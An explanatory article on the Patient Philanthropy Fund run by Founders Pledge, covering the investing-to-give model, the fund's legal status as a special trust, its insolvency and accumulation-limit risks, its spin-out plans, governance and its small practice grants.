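# The Patient Philanthropy Fund: governance, legal structure and safeguards against value drift

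## What the fund is and why its governance matters

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a charitable fund that invests donations and holds them until there is an exceptional chance to protect humanity's long-term future. The wait may last years, decades or centuries. Founders Pledge, a London charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money they have pledged, launched the fund in October 2021 and still runs it. Anyone can donate, not just Founders Pledge members.

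In late 2026, Founders Pledge's web page *Patient Philanthropy Fund* listed the amount invested as $3,249,320 (£2,406,904). The figure is undated, so it may be older than the rest of the page. At launch the money went into a low-fee global stock index fund, and the plan is to widen the investments once the balance reaches $10 million. Founders Pledge pays the running costs, so none come out of donations. The fund makes only one small grant a year, for practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, a nonprofit that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

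The fund is small. The group of charities around Founders Pledge took in £245.8 million in 2024, according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). That is about a hundred times the fund's balance, and most of it goes to other charities fairly quickly. Founders Pledge also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which has much the same aim as the patient fund but makes grants on a rolling basis. In *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, Founders Pledge calls the patient fund "an experiment in investing to give" and advises donors to choose partly by when they expect the worst dangers. Donors who think the great threats are close, and that money can reduce them today, have reason to prefer the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, while those who expect them later, or fear a surprise that will need hundreds of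 millions of dollars at once, have reason to save through the patient fund.

### Investing to give

Investing to give means investing money now in order to donate it later, when it is expected to do more good. Benjamin Franklin did it. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be invested, with the final payout due 200 years after his death, and in 1990 Boston received about $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. (The bequests were the same size, and one city still ended up with more than twice as much as the other.)

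Whether a donor today should copy Franklin is partly a question of arithmetic, and Founders Pledge, in its *Investing to give report* (2020), tried to do the sum. The report imagines a donor called Mary, who has $1 million and cares about people equally wherever and whenever they live. She can give the money to the best opportunity available now, or put it into stock market index funds and give it away in ten years. The model compares the two:

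impact in ten years = impact today × financial returns × persistence × difference in cost-effectiveness

Financial returns are the growth of the money. Persistence is the extent to which the money will still go to high-impact causes after ten years. The last factor compares the best opportunity Mary could find and fund in ten years with the best one she can find now. The product of the three factors is the impact of waiting relative to giving today, so waiting has more impact if the product is above one.

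In a hypothetical example where the money doubles and persistence is 0.9, the ratio is 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 if the opportunities are as good as before. If the best opportunities are only half as good, the ratio falls to 0.9 and Mary should have given at once. If ten years of research have found an opportunity ten times as good, the ratio is 18.

The real model used ranges instead of single numbers. Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that investing beats giving now, with a mean ratio of nine. It put a 90% probability on the true ratio being between 0.1 and almost 40.

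The ratio of nine is an average pulled up by a minority of very large gains, and a typical run of the model shows a much smaller benefit from waiting ten years. As a rough check, a lognormal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values) fitted to the two ends of the interval has a mean of about ten and gives a 65% chance of a ratio above one, both close to the published figures. Its median is only about two, so the middle outcome is roughly a doubling of the good done. The average is so much higher than the median because Mary can lose at most everything, while her possible gains have no such limit.

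The doubling comes mostly from the stock market. Founders Pledge looked at fifty years of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and judged that an investor could typically double their money in a decade. If prices rose 2.5% a year, the doubled sum would buy only about 56% more than the original sum buys today. The much larger gains come from what Founders Pledge calls exogenous learning, meaning discoveries that other people make whether or not Mary gives. These include new research, new kinds of charitable work tried by others, and moral progress. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed thought exogenous learning would do more than anything else to improve the giving opportunities available in ten years, and many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement.

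The estimates of future learning are the least certain part of the model and affect the mean most. They rest on expert surveys and extrapolation from past data. The experts disagreed, and Founders Pledge reported important limits in how it had chosen and questioned them. It also thought it somewhat plausible that the best opportunities would get worse as more donors with similar aims arrived and funded them first. Its results for other goals show how much the mean depends on learning. For helping people alive today, where researchers have already studied the options much more heavily, the mean ratio was only 2.1 and the chance that waiting does more good was 50%. For reducing animal suffering, the figures were 4.2 and 60%.

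Mary's choice also leaves out a serious alternative, which is to make gifts that work like investments by bringing in more money or more capable people for the best causes later on. Persuading other people to save for charity is an example. Founders Pledge excluded such gifts from the calculation but said that their returns could match or beat those of the stock market. In a comment on *Investing to Give* (Hoeijmakers, 2020), the forum post in which the lead researcher, Sjir Hoeijmakers, presented the report, one reader asked a related question: if future insights are worth so much, why not pay for the research now and get them sooner? Hoeijmakers replied that some insights have to come before others, that another funder might pay for the work anyway, and that a young field can absorb only so much money before it has trained more researchers. These are decent reasons for holding some money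 back, but they don't establish how much to hold back.

The ten-year limit, on the other hand, probably makes the model undervalue waiting. A real fund does not have to set a spending date in advance. It can wait for a rare opportunity and spend when one appears, a strategy the report calls "watch then pounce". Donors who give now lose that option. Even so, Founders Pledge did not confidently claim that investing beats giving now. It found the idea plausible enough for donors to consider for part of their giving, and to justify building a fund.

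### From proposal to launch

In January 2020 Founders Pledge said it was considering a fund that might invest for centuries or even millennia. It asked the effective altruism community, a loose movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, for criticism, lawyers who knew about trusts, and examples of institutions that had lasted. Much of the inspiration came from Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute who studies when philanthropists should give.

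The 2020 proposal listed reasons for and against the idea. One reason against it was that the present might be among the most influential times in history, in which case waiting would be a mistake. The others were that someone might take the fund's money, or that control of the fund might pass to people with worse values or judgement. Its planners therefore saw governance as part of the case for or against the fund before they had a legal structure or a settled name.

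Hoeijmakers published the report on 30 October 2020. Founders Pledge opened the fund on 27 October 2021, "after nearly two years of preparations" (Hoeijmakers, 2021, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). It began with $1 million from a group of early donors. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Ignaz Forstmeier, a co-founder of the software company Personio, among them. The balance has roughly tripled since then through new donations and investment growth.

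### Why waiting is a governance problem

Most donors can check how a charity uses their money, because it spends the gift within a year or two, and they can give elsewhere next time if the results disappoint them. Donors to the Patient Philanthropy Fund mostly give up that check. The grant that justifies the long wait may come long after they have died, and people they will never meet will choose it, under charity and tax laws that have not yet been written. Most of the intended beneficiaries have not been born, so they can't object to a bad choice either.

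The fund's record of grants doesn't help much in the meantime either. Founders Pledge wrote of 2025 that "a quiet year is exactly what safeguarding the long-term future looks like". That fits the fund's logic, but a neglected fund would have quiet years too. The fund also has little outside endorsement. According to its page *Founders Pledge*, Giving What We Can used to recommend the fund but stopped when it restricted its list to organisations backed by evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on. This was a change of policy, not a judgement of the fund, and Giving What We Can still accepts donations for it. But it leaves donors relying heavily on what Founders Pledge tells them.

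One risk is value drift, in which the aims of the people or institution controlling the fund move away from its purpose. Suppose that in 2080 a new committee cares mostly about opera and has persuaded itself that humanity's long-term survival depends on great art. The committee might be entirely honest, but the money would still go to something the donors never meant to support. Writing down the purpose in rigid detail is a poor solution, because the strongest argument for waiting to spend the money is that people will learn more about what is worth funding. Managers need the freedom to act on what they learn, and that freedom also allows them to depart from the fund's purpose.

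Expropriation is the loss of the fund's money to outsiders, for example through seizure, taxation or a change in the law. A government short of cash could put a yearly tax on any charity that had held savings for more than twenty years. The fund would then lose the money even though its managers had done what the donors wanted. A large fund that has visibly spent almost nothing for decades might be a tempting target.

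Another risk is institutional failure, in which the organisation looking after the money runs out of funds, staff or competence. For example, Founders Pledge could lose a few large donors and be unable to pay the people who manage the fund. It reported that 47% of the income for its running costs in 2024 came from outside its membership, and warned that a sudden loss of support could severely affect its operations. At the end of that year, the group had enough unrestricted cash for about 19 months, or 27 months including money donors had already committed. The auditors found no material uncertainty about its ability to carry on for at least another year. This is a comfortable position for an ordinary charity, but the Patient Philanthropy Fund may need looking after for centuries.

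In the 2020 model, all of these dangers fall under persistence, the factor that affected the result least, though the model covered only the next ten years.

### The legal terms and the bodies involved

In a trust, a person or company called the trustee holds property but must use it for somebody else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Charities also call the members of their governing boards trustees. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Founders Pledge Ltd*, describes these trustees as the people responsible for controlling a charity's work, management and administration, and lists seven of them for Founders Pledge. The two uses are easy to confuse here because the trustee of the Patient Philanthropy Fund is Founders Pledge, a company that has trustees of its own.

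A restricted fund is money that a charity may use only for the purpose for which it was given. If a donor gives $1,000 to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, Founders Pledge cannot spend it on a retreat for its members, even if it is short of money. A charity's trustees can spend general, or unrestricted, funds as they see fit within the charity's overall aims.

The host charity is Founders Pledge Ltd, which was called Founders For Good when the fund began. It holds the money as a special trust, which means that it administers the money on separate trusts for a particular part of its purposes. A Management Committee runs the fund and decides on grants. Trammell and Hoeijmakers have sat on it since the launch. Founders Pledge plans eventually to hand the whole fund over to an independent charity, which does not exist yet.

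## How the money is legally held

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is not a legal person, so it can't own shares or sign contracts. Founders Pledge Ltd does both in its own name. In its 2024 accounts, which its chair signed in September 2025, Founders Pledge confirms that it is the sole trustee of the fund, which is a special trust. Anyone who gives to the fund is therefore giving to Founders Pledge Ltd on particular terms. The safety of the gift depends on those terms and on whether a court would enforce them.

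### The fund in the accounts

Founders Pledge's accounts give no separate figures for the Patient Philanthropy Fund. A charity's statement of funds shows how much came into and went out of each fund during the year, but Founders Pledge puts all its restricted money on one line, the "pledge fulfilment fund", which stood at £111.7 million at the end of 2024. The text below the table describes the Patient Philanthropy Fund in three paragraphs.

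Founders Pledge's accounts allow a good guess at the fund's balance. Excluding its American and German subsidiaries, Founders Pledge Ltd held listed investments worth £2,056,805 at the end of 2024. According to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), the fund was worth about £1.99 million that November. The dates also fit. The fund made its first investment in February 2022, and the Charity Commission's register shows no long-term investments for Founders Pledge at the end of 2021 and £1.25 million a year later. If the listed investments are the fund, Founders Pledge added only £29,716 to it in 2024, while rising prices added £292,322. But Founders Pledge doesn't say that they are the fund, and the auditors' opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so it doesn't verify the balance shown on the fund's web page.

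During 2024 Founders Pledge also moved £5,324,874 from restricted to unrestricted funds, after moving £1,683,217 the year before. Its one-sentence explanation is that it was realigning the restricted balances and reconciling them with its donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants). Nothing suggests that any of this money came from the patient fund, and most of it can't have, because the transfer was more than twice the fund's apparent size. A donor might still reasonably want to check, but nobody outside Founders Pledge can until the table has a separate row for the fund.

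(Newer accounts may exist by now. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd* still ended with 2024 in June 2026, but Founders Pledge usually files in October.)

The objects of Founders Pledge Ltd (the purposes its constitution allows) give the fund almost no protection. According to the Charity Commission's register, the company may promote better ways of raising money for charity, teach people in the technology industry how to make charities more effective, and pursue any other purpose that is charitable in English law, in whatever way its trustees "in their absolute discretion think fit". If the fund were part of the company's general money, the trustees could lawfully spend it on any charitable purpose, such as a charitable opera house.

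The special trust stops them, so its wording matters. Founders Pledge describes the trust in its accounts, on the fund's web page and in the three-year review, but never quotes the terms. A donor who reads all three still won't know exactly how the trust defines its purpose, whether Founders Pledge can amend it, or what powers it gives over income. The trustees' report mentions "a deed of trust", but as the governing document of Founders Pledge Ltd. The register lists the company's governing document as its memorandum and articles, as is normal for a company, so the phrase is probably a mistake and not a reference to the fund's own deed.

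### If Founders Pledge became insolvent

When a company can't pay its debts, an administrator or liquidator shares out its property among the creditors. Property that the company holds on trust is not its own, so in principle the creditors can't have it. This is why the Patient Philanthropy Fund should survive if its host fails. But it can be hard to prove that a trust exists, and the Wedgwood Museum in Staffordshire failed to do so in 2011.

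The pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood and Sons had built up a historic collection over many decades. It set up a charitable company to run a museum, and in 1964 it gave the collection to that company, handing over one vase from 1769 to represent the whole. The gift was meant to keep the collection safe if the pottery business failed. Everyone involved believed the collection would be permanent and that nobody could sell it.

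The Wedgwood group collapsed in 2009. Five of the Wedgwood Museum's staff were among the 7,000 members of the group's pension scheme, according to Civil Society's *High Court says Wedgwood Museum collection can be sold*. Pension law made the last solvent employer in the scheme, which was the museum, liable for the whole deficit. Its own employees' share would have been about £100,000, but its liabilities came to £134.7 million. The collection was worth between £11.5 million and £18 million.

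The Attorney General argued that the museum held the collection on a special charitable trust, out of the creditors' reach. In *Young & Anor v HM Attorney General & Ors*, Judge Purle (2011) disagreed. A charitable company normally owns its assets outright and uses them for its objects. It can also hold particular assets on a separate trust, but only if someone has expressly declared the trust or people's conduct makes sense only if one exists. Purle found neither. The 1964 deed did refer to a trust, but the beneficiary of that trust was the museum company itself. The word "trust" in the company's name was not enough. A clause in the company's constitution restricted sales from the collection, but such a restriction binds a company only until it becomes insolvent.

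The donors' intentions didn't protect individual items from the creditors either. The composer Ralph Vaughan Williams, a relative of the Wedgwoods, had given family pictures in the 1940s, and a director of the firm worried at the time that he thought they were going to "a special Wedgwood trust". Phoebe Wedgwood had given a family portrait by George Stubbs on the understanding that the museum would display it prominently. Purle treated both as unconditional gifts. Some of the museum's later accounts separated restricted from unrestricted funds, which suggested that some property was held on trust, but Purle attributed this largely to accounting rules and the assumptions of the people who drew them up. The collection was therefore available to the creditors.

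The Patient Philanthropy Fund is in a much better position than the museum was. Founders Pledge has publicly called it a special trust from the start, and invites donations to it as a fund with its own purpose. Founders Pledge also runs a defined contribution pension scheme, in which the employer owes contributions but doesn't promise a particular pension, so it is not exposed to a deficit like Wedgwood's. But calling the fund a special trust in the accounts wouldn't settle a dispute with creditors. A signed declaration of trust would be far better evidence, especially if it matches the wording donors agree to and the investments are held in a separate account. Founders Pledge may well have all of these, but its accounts and the fund's page don't show whether it does.

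Even a genuine trust doesn't fully protect the fund if the trustee becomes insolvent. A trustee who properly incurs a debt on behalf of a trust is entitled to pay it out of the trust's property. Maitland Chambers' *Can a charity's assets be protected from creditors* explains that if the trustee is insolvent, the creditor can take over that right and claim against the trust directly. (Purle put off this question for lack of evidence, and it no longer mattered once there turned out to be no trust.) Suppose that Founders Pledge hires an investment adviser for the fund and then fails before paying the bill. The adviser may be able to recover the fee from the fund. A hotel with an unpaid bill for a members' retreat should not be able to, since that debt has nothing to do with the fund. The fund currently owns an index fund and makes one tiny grant a year, so Founders Pledge can't be incurring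 many debts on its behalf. It would incur more for a $100 million fund with private investments and large grants.

A host can also expose its projects to legal trouble without becoming insolvent. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, housed many of the best-known effective altruism organisations, including Giving What We Can, as projects without legal identities of their own. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the projects shared the legal exposure created by FTX's donations to their hosts. In 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's estate about $27 million and began moving its projects into separate organisations. A special trust should protect the patient fund from claims against the host's general money. It would offer less protection if the tainted donation had gone to the fund itself, and an investigation of the host would still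 distract the fund's managers.

### The 21-year limit on accumulating income

The fund's plan depends on compounding, so it has to reinvest its dividends, which lawyers call accumulation. English law has restricted accumulation since 1800, originally out of fear that a private fortune could grow large enough to threaten the country's economic independence or even the power of the Crown. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* removed the old restrictions for most new trusts, but section 14 kept a 21-year limit for charitable ones. That section has been in force since 6 April 2010, more than a decade before the fund opened.

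The limit appears to cover the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Section 14 applies when someone provides for property to be held on trust for charitable purposes, and a special trust fits that description. The lack of a formal deed would not matter, because the Act treats informal arrangements as if they were written. The 21 years start on the first day the trustee must or may accumulate income. Founders Pledge opened the fund in October 2021 and first invested its money in February 2022, so the power to accumulate should run out in October 2042 or early in 2043. Later donations might each have their own 21 years. The Act has no express rule for a pool that many people pay into over decades.

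After the period ends, the trustee would keep the original donations and all the income already added to them, but would have to spend each year's new income on the fund's purposes. The limit applies only to income. The Act does not define the word, but trust law ordinarily counts dividends and interest as income and a rise in a share's price as capital, so the trustee could still hold shares indefinitely as their prices rose.

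Over a long enough period, the loss of the dividends would still be enormous. Founders Pledge opened its three-year review with the prospect of multiplying a gift by 750,000, which is what a return of 7% a year gives after two centuries. Suppose that two of those seven percentage points are dividends, and that after 21 years the fund has to spend them. The calculation becomes:

1.07²¹ × 1.05¹⁷⁹ ≈ 26,000

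The gift would still grow a great deal, but to only about a thirtieth of the advertised size, and the fund would have made grants every year for 179 years. Those grants might do a lot of good, but they would turn part of the fund into an ordinary grant-maker.

According to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, one exception to the 21-year limit applies where a court or the Charity Commission has provided for the accumulation. Founders Pledge mentions Commission guidance in its accounts when it describes its role as trustee, but following guidance is not the same as having an order. This looks like the most promising exception for the fund, since Founders Pledge has about sixteen years left to seek such an order.

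A trust may also accumulate until the death of its settlor, the person who created it, or of one particular settlor if there are several. If the fund's terms had named a 30-year-old donor who went on to live to 90, it could have accumulated for sixty years, which is still well short of centuries. If Founders Pledge Ltd created the trust by its own declaration, this option would not apply, because the settlor is a company and cannot die.

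A further exception concerns endowments, which are gifts that a charity keeps as capital. Some charities invest an endowment for total return, which means they pool dividends with price gains and decide how much of the total to spend. The *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* describe the Charity Commission's power to make regulations that let such charities accumulate income free of the 21-year limit. It's unclear whether the patient fund could benefit. The Charity Commission's figures show no endowment income for Founders Pledge from 2020 to 2024, which suggests that the charity has been recording gifts to the fund as ordinary restricted donations. However, the Wedgwood case is a reason not to treat an accounting category as proof of legal status.

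### American courts and the payout rule

A fund that moved abroad to escape the English limit might run into other obstacles. In the 1940s and 1950s, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up a series of trusts to accumulate most of their income for between 500 and 1,000 years. The money would then go to the state of Pennsylvania, which Holdeen hoped would no longer need to tax anyone. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to allow the accumulation, which it considered unreasonable, and the income went to the Unitarian Universalists, who had been due only a small share of it. The case doesn't bind English courts, but it shows that a court may reject a very long accumulation period even where the law sets no fixed limit.

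American tax law limits saving much sooner, because a private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. For the Patient Philanthropy Fund, that would mean about $162,000 a year, thirty times the grant it made in 2025. If investments return 7% a year after inflation, a foundation that pays out 5% grows by about 2% a year and takes 35 years to double its money instead of ten.

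The 5% payout rule does not apply to the patient fund because a British charity holds it, but it could matter if Founders Pledge ever moved the money to the United States. The status of its American arm, Founders Pledge Inc, is slightly confusing. The accounts list it as a private foundation, but ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* records that it operated a donor-advised fund, and in the United States it is usually public charities that run these. Donor-advised funds have no 5% rule of their own, so the legal form of any American organisation holding the money would matter a lot.

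### The planned spin-out

At launch, Founders Pledge promised to spin the fund out as an independent organisation when it reached $100 million, or after ten years if it had at least $10 million by then. The 2024 review repeated those terms. On the fund's current page, Founders Pledge promises a spin-out after ten years or at $100 million, without mentioning the $10 million minimum. The page doesn't explain the omission, so it may be a change of policy or just shorter wording.

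Founders Pledge accepted from the beginning that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. It chose $10 million as roughly the size at which a fund can start to make private equity investments, given transaction costs, the need to manage risk and the difficulty of accessing good deals. It expected that a $100 million fund could make every type of investment and cover its own costs. It also thought that a fund of that size would be more responsibility than the Founders Pledge board would want, and too large a part of the organisation's work. It included the ten-year date to make the commitment to a spin-out clear.

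Ten years from the launch is October 2031. To grow from $3.25 million to $10 million in five years, the fund needs to gain about 25% a year from returns and donations together. Founders Pledge's 7% return, which is after inflation, would alone take it to about $4.6 million. The threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so with inflation of 2.5% a year, the comparable balance would be about $5.2 million, roughly half of what the fund needs. To reach $100 million by October 2031, the fund would have to almost double every year.

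The fund has so far grown much more slowly than this, from about $2.58 million in November 2024 to $3.25 million in late 2026, or around 12% a year if the latest figure is up to date. In the 2024 review, Founders Pledge hoped to reach $10 million "within the next couple of years", a period that has now passed. With returns of 7%, the fund would need donations of about $950,000 a year to get there by 2031. In its first three years it invested donations of about $1.97 million, presumably including the $1 million it started with. If so, it would now have to raise about as much each year as it raised in those three years on top of the starting sum. One very large gift could make up the difference, like the $40 million a single donor gave to Founders Pledge's climate fund in 2024.

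Without such a gift, the lack of a minimum fund size matters. Under the original terms, a fund with $5 million in 2031 would not have to leave Founders Pledge and would face no further deadline to do so. Under the terms on the current page, it would become a very small independent charity. Founders Pledge has promised to pay the running costs only until the spin-out, and its general accounting policy is to charge the cost of administering a restricted fund to that fund. If an independent charity spent $100,000 a year on an accountant, an audit and a part-time manager, that would be 2% of a $5 million fund, more than a quarter of a 7% return, but only 0.1% of a $100 million fund. The original plan also left preparation for independence until the fund held between $10 million and $100 million, a phase that a $5 million fund would not have reached.

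If the new charity is a company that owns the money outright, the 21-year limit on accumulation appears not to apply, because section 14 covers only property held on trust. But the company's creditors could reach all of the money, as they could at the Wedgwood Museum. If the new charity holds the money on trust, the money stays protected from the charity's general creditors, but the limit still applies.

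Founders Pledge may not be free to choose how the new charity will hold the money Founders Pledge already has. Purle pointed out that if the Wedgwood collection had already been held on charitable trust in 1964, giving it to a new company would not have ended that trust. By the same reasoning, donations to the patient fund today will probably stay bound by today's terms after they move to the new charity, unless those terms allow Founders Pledge to hand the money over outright.

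## Who decides, and when money is paid out

The trustees of Founders Pledge Ltd choose their own successors. A candidate first meets existing trustees one at a time. If at least two of them want to go ahead, the board votes, and the candidate needs a two-thirds majority, which is five votes on the board of seven listed in the 2024 accounts. The company has no shareholders and the trustees are its only members, so nobody outside the board can vote them out. Of the six trustees at the end of 2021, only Vikrant Bhargava, Robert Chapman and Luke Ding were still serving at the end of 2024, after the fund's first three years.

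Donors have no vote. When Founders Pledge (2020) asked for ideas about governance, one commenter suggested letting donors vote on grants, with the votes of dead donors passing to living ones. Founders Pledge chose a committee of experts instead.

### What Founders Pledge has delegated

Founders Pledge, as the fund's sole trustee, has reported in its accounts since 2021 that it has "devolved all management responsibilities" for the fund to the Management Committee.

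Other statements make the division of work less clear. In June 2022 Founders Pledge registered the fund as a linked charity, which the Charity Commission treats as part of another charity. Founders Pledge said in that year's accounts that this would let it separate the fund later, and that until then it would manage the fund's governance, finances, audit and all other operations. In the 2024 accounts, it added that its trustees or senior staff approve all grants. The committee probably picks the fund's grants, and Founders Pledge checks them and makes the payments. If so, Founders Pledge can block a grant, but it doesn't say in its accounts when it would.

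Under English law, the Trustee Act 2000 by default lets the trustees of a charitable trust use agents to carry out decisions the trustees have already made, invest the money and raise funds, but not to choose the grants. A trust's own terms can allow more, and a charitable company's board can delegate powers to a committee if the company's articles allow it. The Management Committee's power over grants should therefore come from the terms of the special trust or from the company's articles. Founders Pledge doesn't specify which in its accounts.

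A trustee that delegates a job is still responsible for supervising it. If it delegates under the Act, it must choose its agents with reasonable care, review how the arrangement is working and step in when necessary. If it does this properly, it is not liable for an agent's mistakes. If the committee voted to give $1 million to repair flooded houses in Yorkshire, the board would have to stop the payment, because the repairs have nothing to do with humanity's long-term future. If the committee instead voted to spend the money on a vaccine stockpile that the board considered poor value, the board would have to check whether the terms of the delegation let it overrule the committee on a question of judgement.

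At the launch, Hoeijmakers referred readers to the fund's website for its governance structure and grant-making policy. The current page covers both in a few sentences. Founders Pledge appointed the original committee, so it can presumably dismiss members too, but neither the page nor the accounts include rules on:

- how long members serve, and who replaces them
- how many members must agree to a grant
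- what a member with a conflict of interest has to do.

Three committee members could commit the whole fund if a simple majority is enough, but a single member could block every large grant if the vote must be unanimous.

### The committee

Founders Pledge lists five members on the fund's page. Eva Vivalt is an economist at the University of Toronto who studies what stops people from using evidence in their decisions. Luke Ding is a full-time investor and philanthropist who used to work at the hedge fund Brevan Howard. Max Daniel makes grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, to build the field of people working on global catastrophic risks. The other two are Sjir Hoeijmakers, the director of research at Giving What We Can, and Philip Trammell. Some of these descriptions may be out of date, since Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

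The committee has become more independent of Founders Pledge since the launch. Two of its four original members had posts there, Ding on the board and Hoeijmakers as a senior researcher. Hoeijmakers has since moved to Giving What We Can and Vivalt has joined, so Ding is now the only member with a formal post at Founders Pledge.

Because Ding sits on both the board and the committee, the board hears about the fund from someone who takes part in its decisions, and could learn of a problem long before it appeared in a written report. But when the board reviews the committee's work, Ding is reviewing his own, and the other trustees may be reluctant to question a colleague who knows far more about the fund than they do. The two organisations' interests could also diverge, for example over who should pay the fund's costs after it becomes independent. Ding can't control either body, because he has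 one of seven votes on the board and one of five on the committee. A rule that he leaves the room when the board discusses the committee would deal with most of the problem, and Founders Pledge may already have one.

A bigger worry is that the committee's members come from a small circle. The fund's page links both Trammell and Vivalt to the Global Priorities Institute. Ding advises the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which Daniel chaired when the patient fund opened. Giving What We Can, where Hoeijmakers works, accepts donations for the fund. These people know the subject and one another well, which should help them act quickly, but they may also share blind spots. Conflicts of interest are likely too, since a promising charity in this field may well already have a grant from Daniel's employer. Trammell also helps decide when the fund should spend its money, though his research did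 much to persuade Founders Pledge that waiting could be worthwhile.

### The payout rule

The fund invests by default. In the 2020 proposal, Founders Pledge said it would spend money only when there was a strong case that a grant would do more good than keeping the money invested. It gave three examples of what might create such a case:

- The risk of expropriation rises sharply.
- Changes in the law or the markets make investing much less attractive.
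- An extraordinary opportunity appears that other funders are unlikely to pay for.

Mary faced the same choice in the investing-to-give model, but the committee faces it every year. The committee should spend when the product of the model's three factors falls below one, and each of these events would lower that product. In the earlier example, with persistence at 0.9, the product was 1.8, so the committee should wait. If a hostile government cuts persistence to 0.5, the product is 1 and the two choices are equally good. If instead an opportunity appears that is twice as good as anything the committee expects later, the product falls to 0.9 and the committee should spend. The bar for spending should be somewhat higher than this, because money spent today can't go to something better next year.

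The bar could also be much higher, depending on how much the committee expects people to learn. Founders Pledge's average for the product in 2020 was nine. Taken literally, this means a new opportunity would have to be nine times as good as the best one available in 2020 for spending to be as good as waiting. A committee that applied that figure strictly could wait a very long time.

Founders Pledge has since made the rule shorter and vaguer. Its current page for the fund promises a grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises", and doesn't mention expropriation or worse conditions for investing. The committee could probably count an impending tax on charitable savings as an extraordinary time, but that would stretch the phrase. Neither version contains a numerical threshold. Founders Pledge also sets no public limit on how much of the fund one large grant could use, or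 on how long the committee may go without making one.

One commenter on the 2020 proposal thought this vagueness was dangerous, arguing that without any pressure to show results, everything would depend on the managers' estimates. A fund that waits might also miss problems like climate change, which would have been cheapest to solve early, and preparing well for a disaster usually costs less than giving money late. The objection is strongest for dangers that grow slowly, because the need may never look extraordinary in any particular year.

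Founders Pledge's clearest example of a sudden danger is a pandemic, which it used to compare its two funds for large-scale risks. It wrote that the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund would act if a pandemic could cause a global catastrophe. The Patient Philanthropy Fund would join in if the pandemic might also threaten humanity's existence, and would use what the other fund had learned to decide where to send the money.

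### The grants so far

Founders Pledge limits yearly practice grants to less than 1% of the fund. It lists three on the fund's page and has described an earlier one elsewhere. The fund's page doesn't name every recipient, but its descriptions match those on Giving What We Can's page about the fund, which names them all.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | Analysis of funding for nuclear security | $2,000 |
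| September 2023 | Emerging Challenges Fund | Work on reducing existential risks | $2,000 |
| August 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
| September 2025 | METR | Tests of what AI systems can do on their own | $5,393 |

The four grants add up to $11,993, or about 0.4% of the late-2026 balance. The METR grant was about 0.17%, while 1% would have been around $32,000. The fund's page lists no grant for 2026, but there may have been one, because the list leaves out the nuclear grant.

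The nuclear grant is the most useful for understanding how the committee works, because Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* describes the decision step by step. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest funders, had announced it was leaving nuclear security. The committee asked Founders Pledge's researchers whether this had created any opportunities. The researchers interviewed experts and concluded that a direct grant of up to $2,000 to a nuclear charity would be mostly symbolic. They suggested paying instead for a short analysis by Alex Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group. The committee discussed the idea, consulted one more expert and agreed. Toma was asked for up to 2,000 words and wrote more than 4,500.

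It was a sensible use of $2,000, because the researchers' rough estimate of the funding gap was over $7 million and a better estimate could help other donors decide whether to step in. Toma put the gap at about $5 million a year after 2023 if no other large funder arrived. Toma also argued that the field had long been short of money, and that some organisations had survived on "philanthropic life support" and perhaps ought to close. A new funder could therefore replace the lost money and would also have unusual power to reshape the field. Founders Pledge later thought it might have done better to pay for a more quantitative study, with forecasts of whether another funder would appear.

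MacArthur's exit was also very close to the kind of event the fund exists for, but the fund was far too small to respond to it. The $2,000 was around 0.1% of the fund, which implies a balance of about $2 million, enough to fill Toma's gap for less than five months. Even the late-2026 balance would fill it for less than eight months. The committee took no strong position on whether donors who care about the long-term future should step in, and for a fund of that size the answer made little practical difference.

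The small grants show that the committee can find a subject, take advice, agree on a recipient and get the money paid. Founders Pledge hopes they will also attract donors and show them how the committee thinks, but the fund's page gives each of the later grants only one sentence. The small grants are a weak test of whether the committee could make a large grant well. A $2 million grant would be about 370 times the size of the METR grant. The committee would have to check whether the recipient could use that much money, negotiate conditions and perhaps sell most of the fund's investments in a falling market. Its members would also have much stronger reasons to disagree with each other or with the board.

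There is no public evidence of how fast the committee can move. The 2023 grant went to a fund run by Longview, a philanthropic adviser whose staff choose which projects receive the fund's money. Longview says the fund can act on urgent opportunities within days. In an emergency, the patient fund might do best to give a large sum to a grant-maker like Longview. It would then rely on that grant-maker's judgement about individual projects, and the committee's own practice in choosing them would matter less.

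It's unclear how a charity with an urgent need should approach the fund. Founders Pledge invites requests for funding on its own website, but on the donation site Every.org it asks charities not to send unsolicited applications. One of these statements is probably out of date.

### Whether AI already justifies a large grant

The $5,393 grant to METR is the most relevant to the committee's own decisions about when to spend. Among other things, METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Founders Pledge described the grant as supporting research that would inform decisions about the timing of AI safety work. The committee needs this kind of information, though such a small grant can't have paid for much of it.

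The committee does not seem to have decided yet that AI justifies a large grant. On the fund's page, Founders Pledge describes 2025 as another year of investing donations and holding them in reserve, but does not explain how the committee weighed the progress of AI. Elsewhere, Founders Pledge leaves current AI safety work to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and writes that the patient fund's moment "may be decades away".

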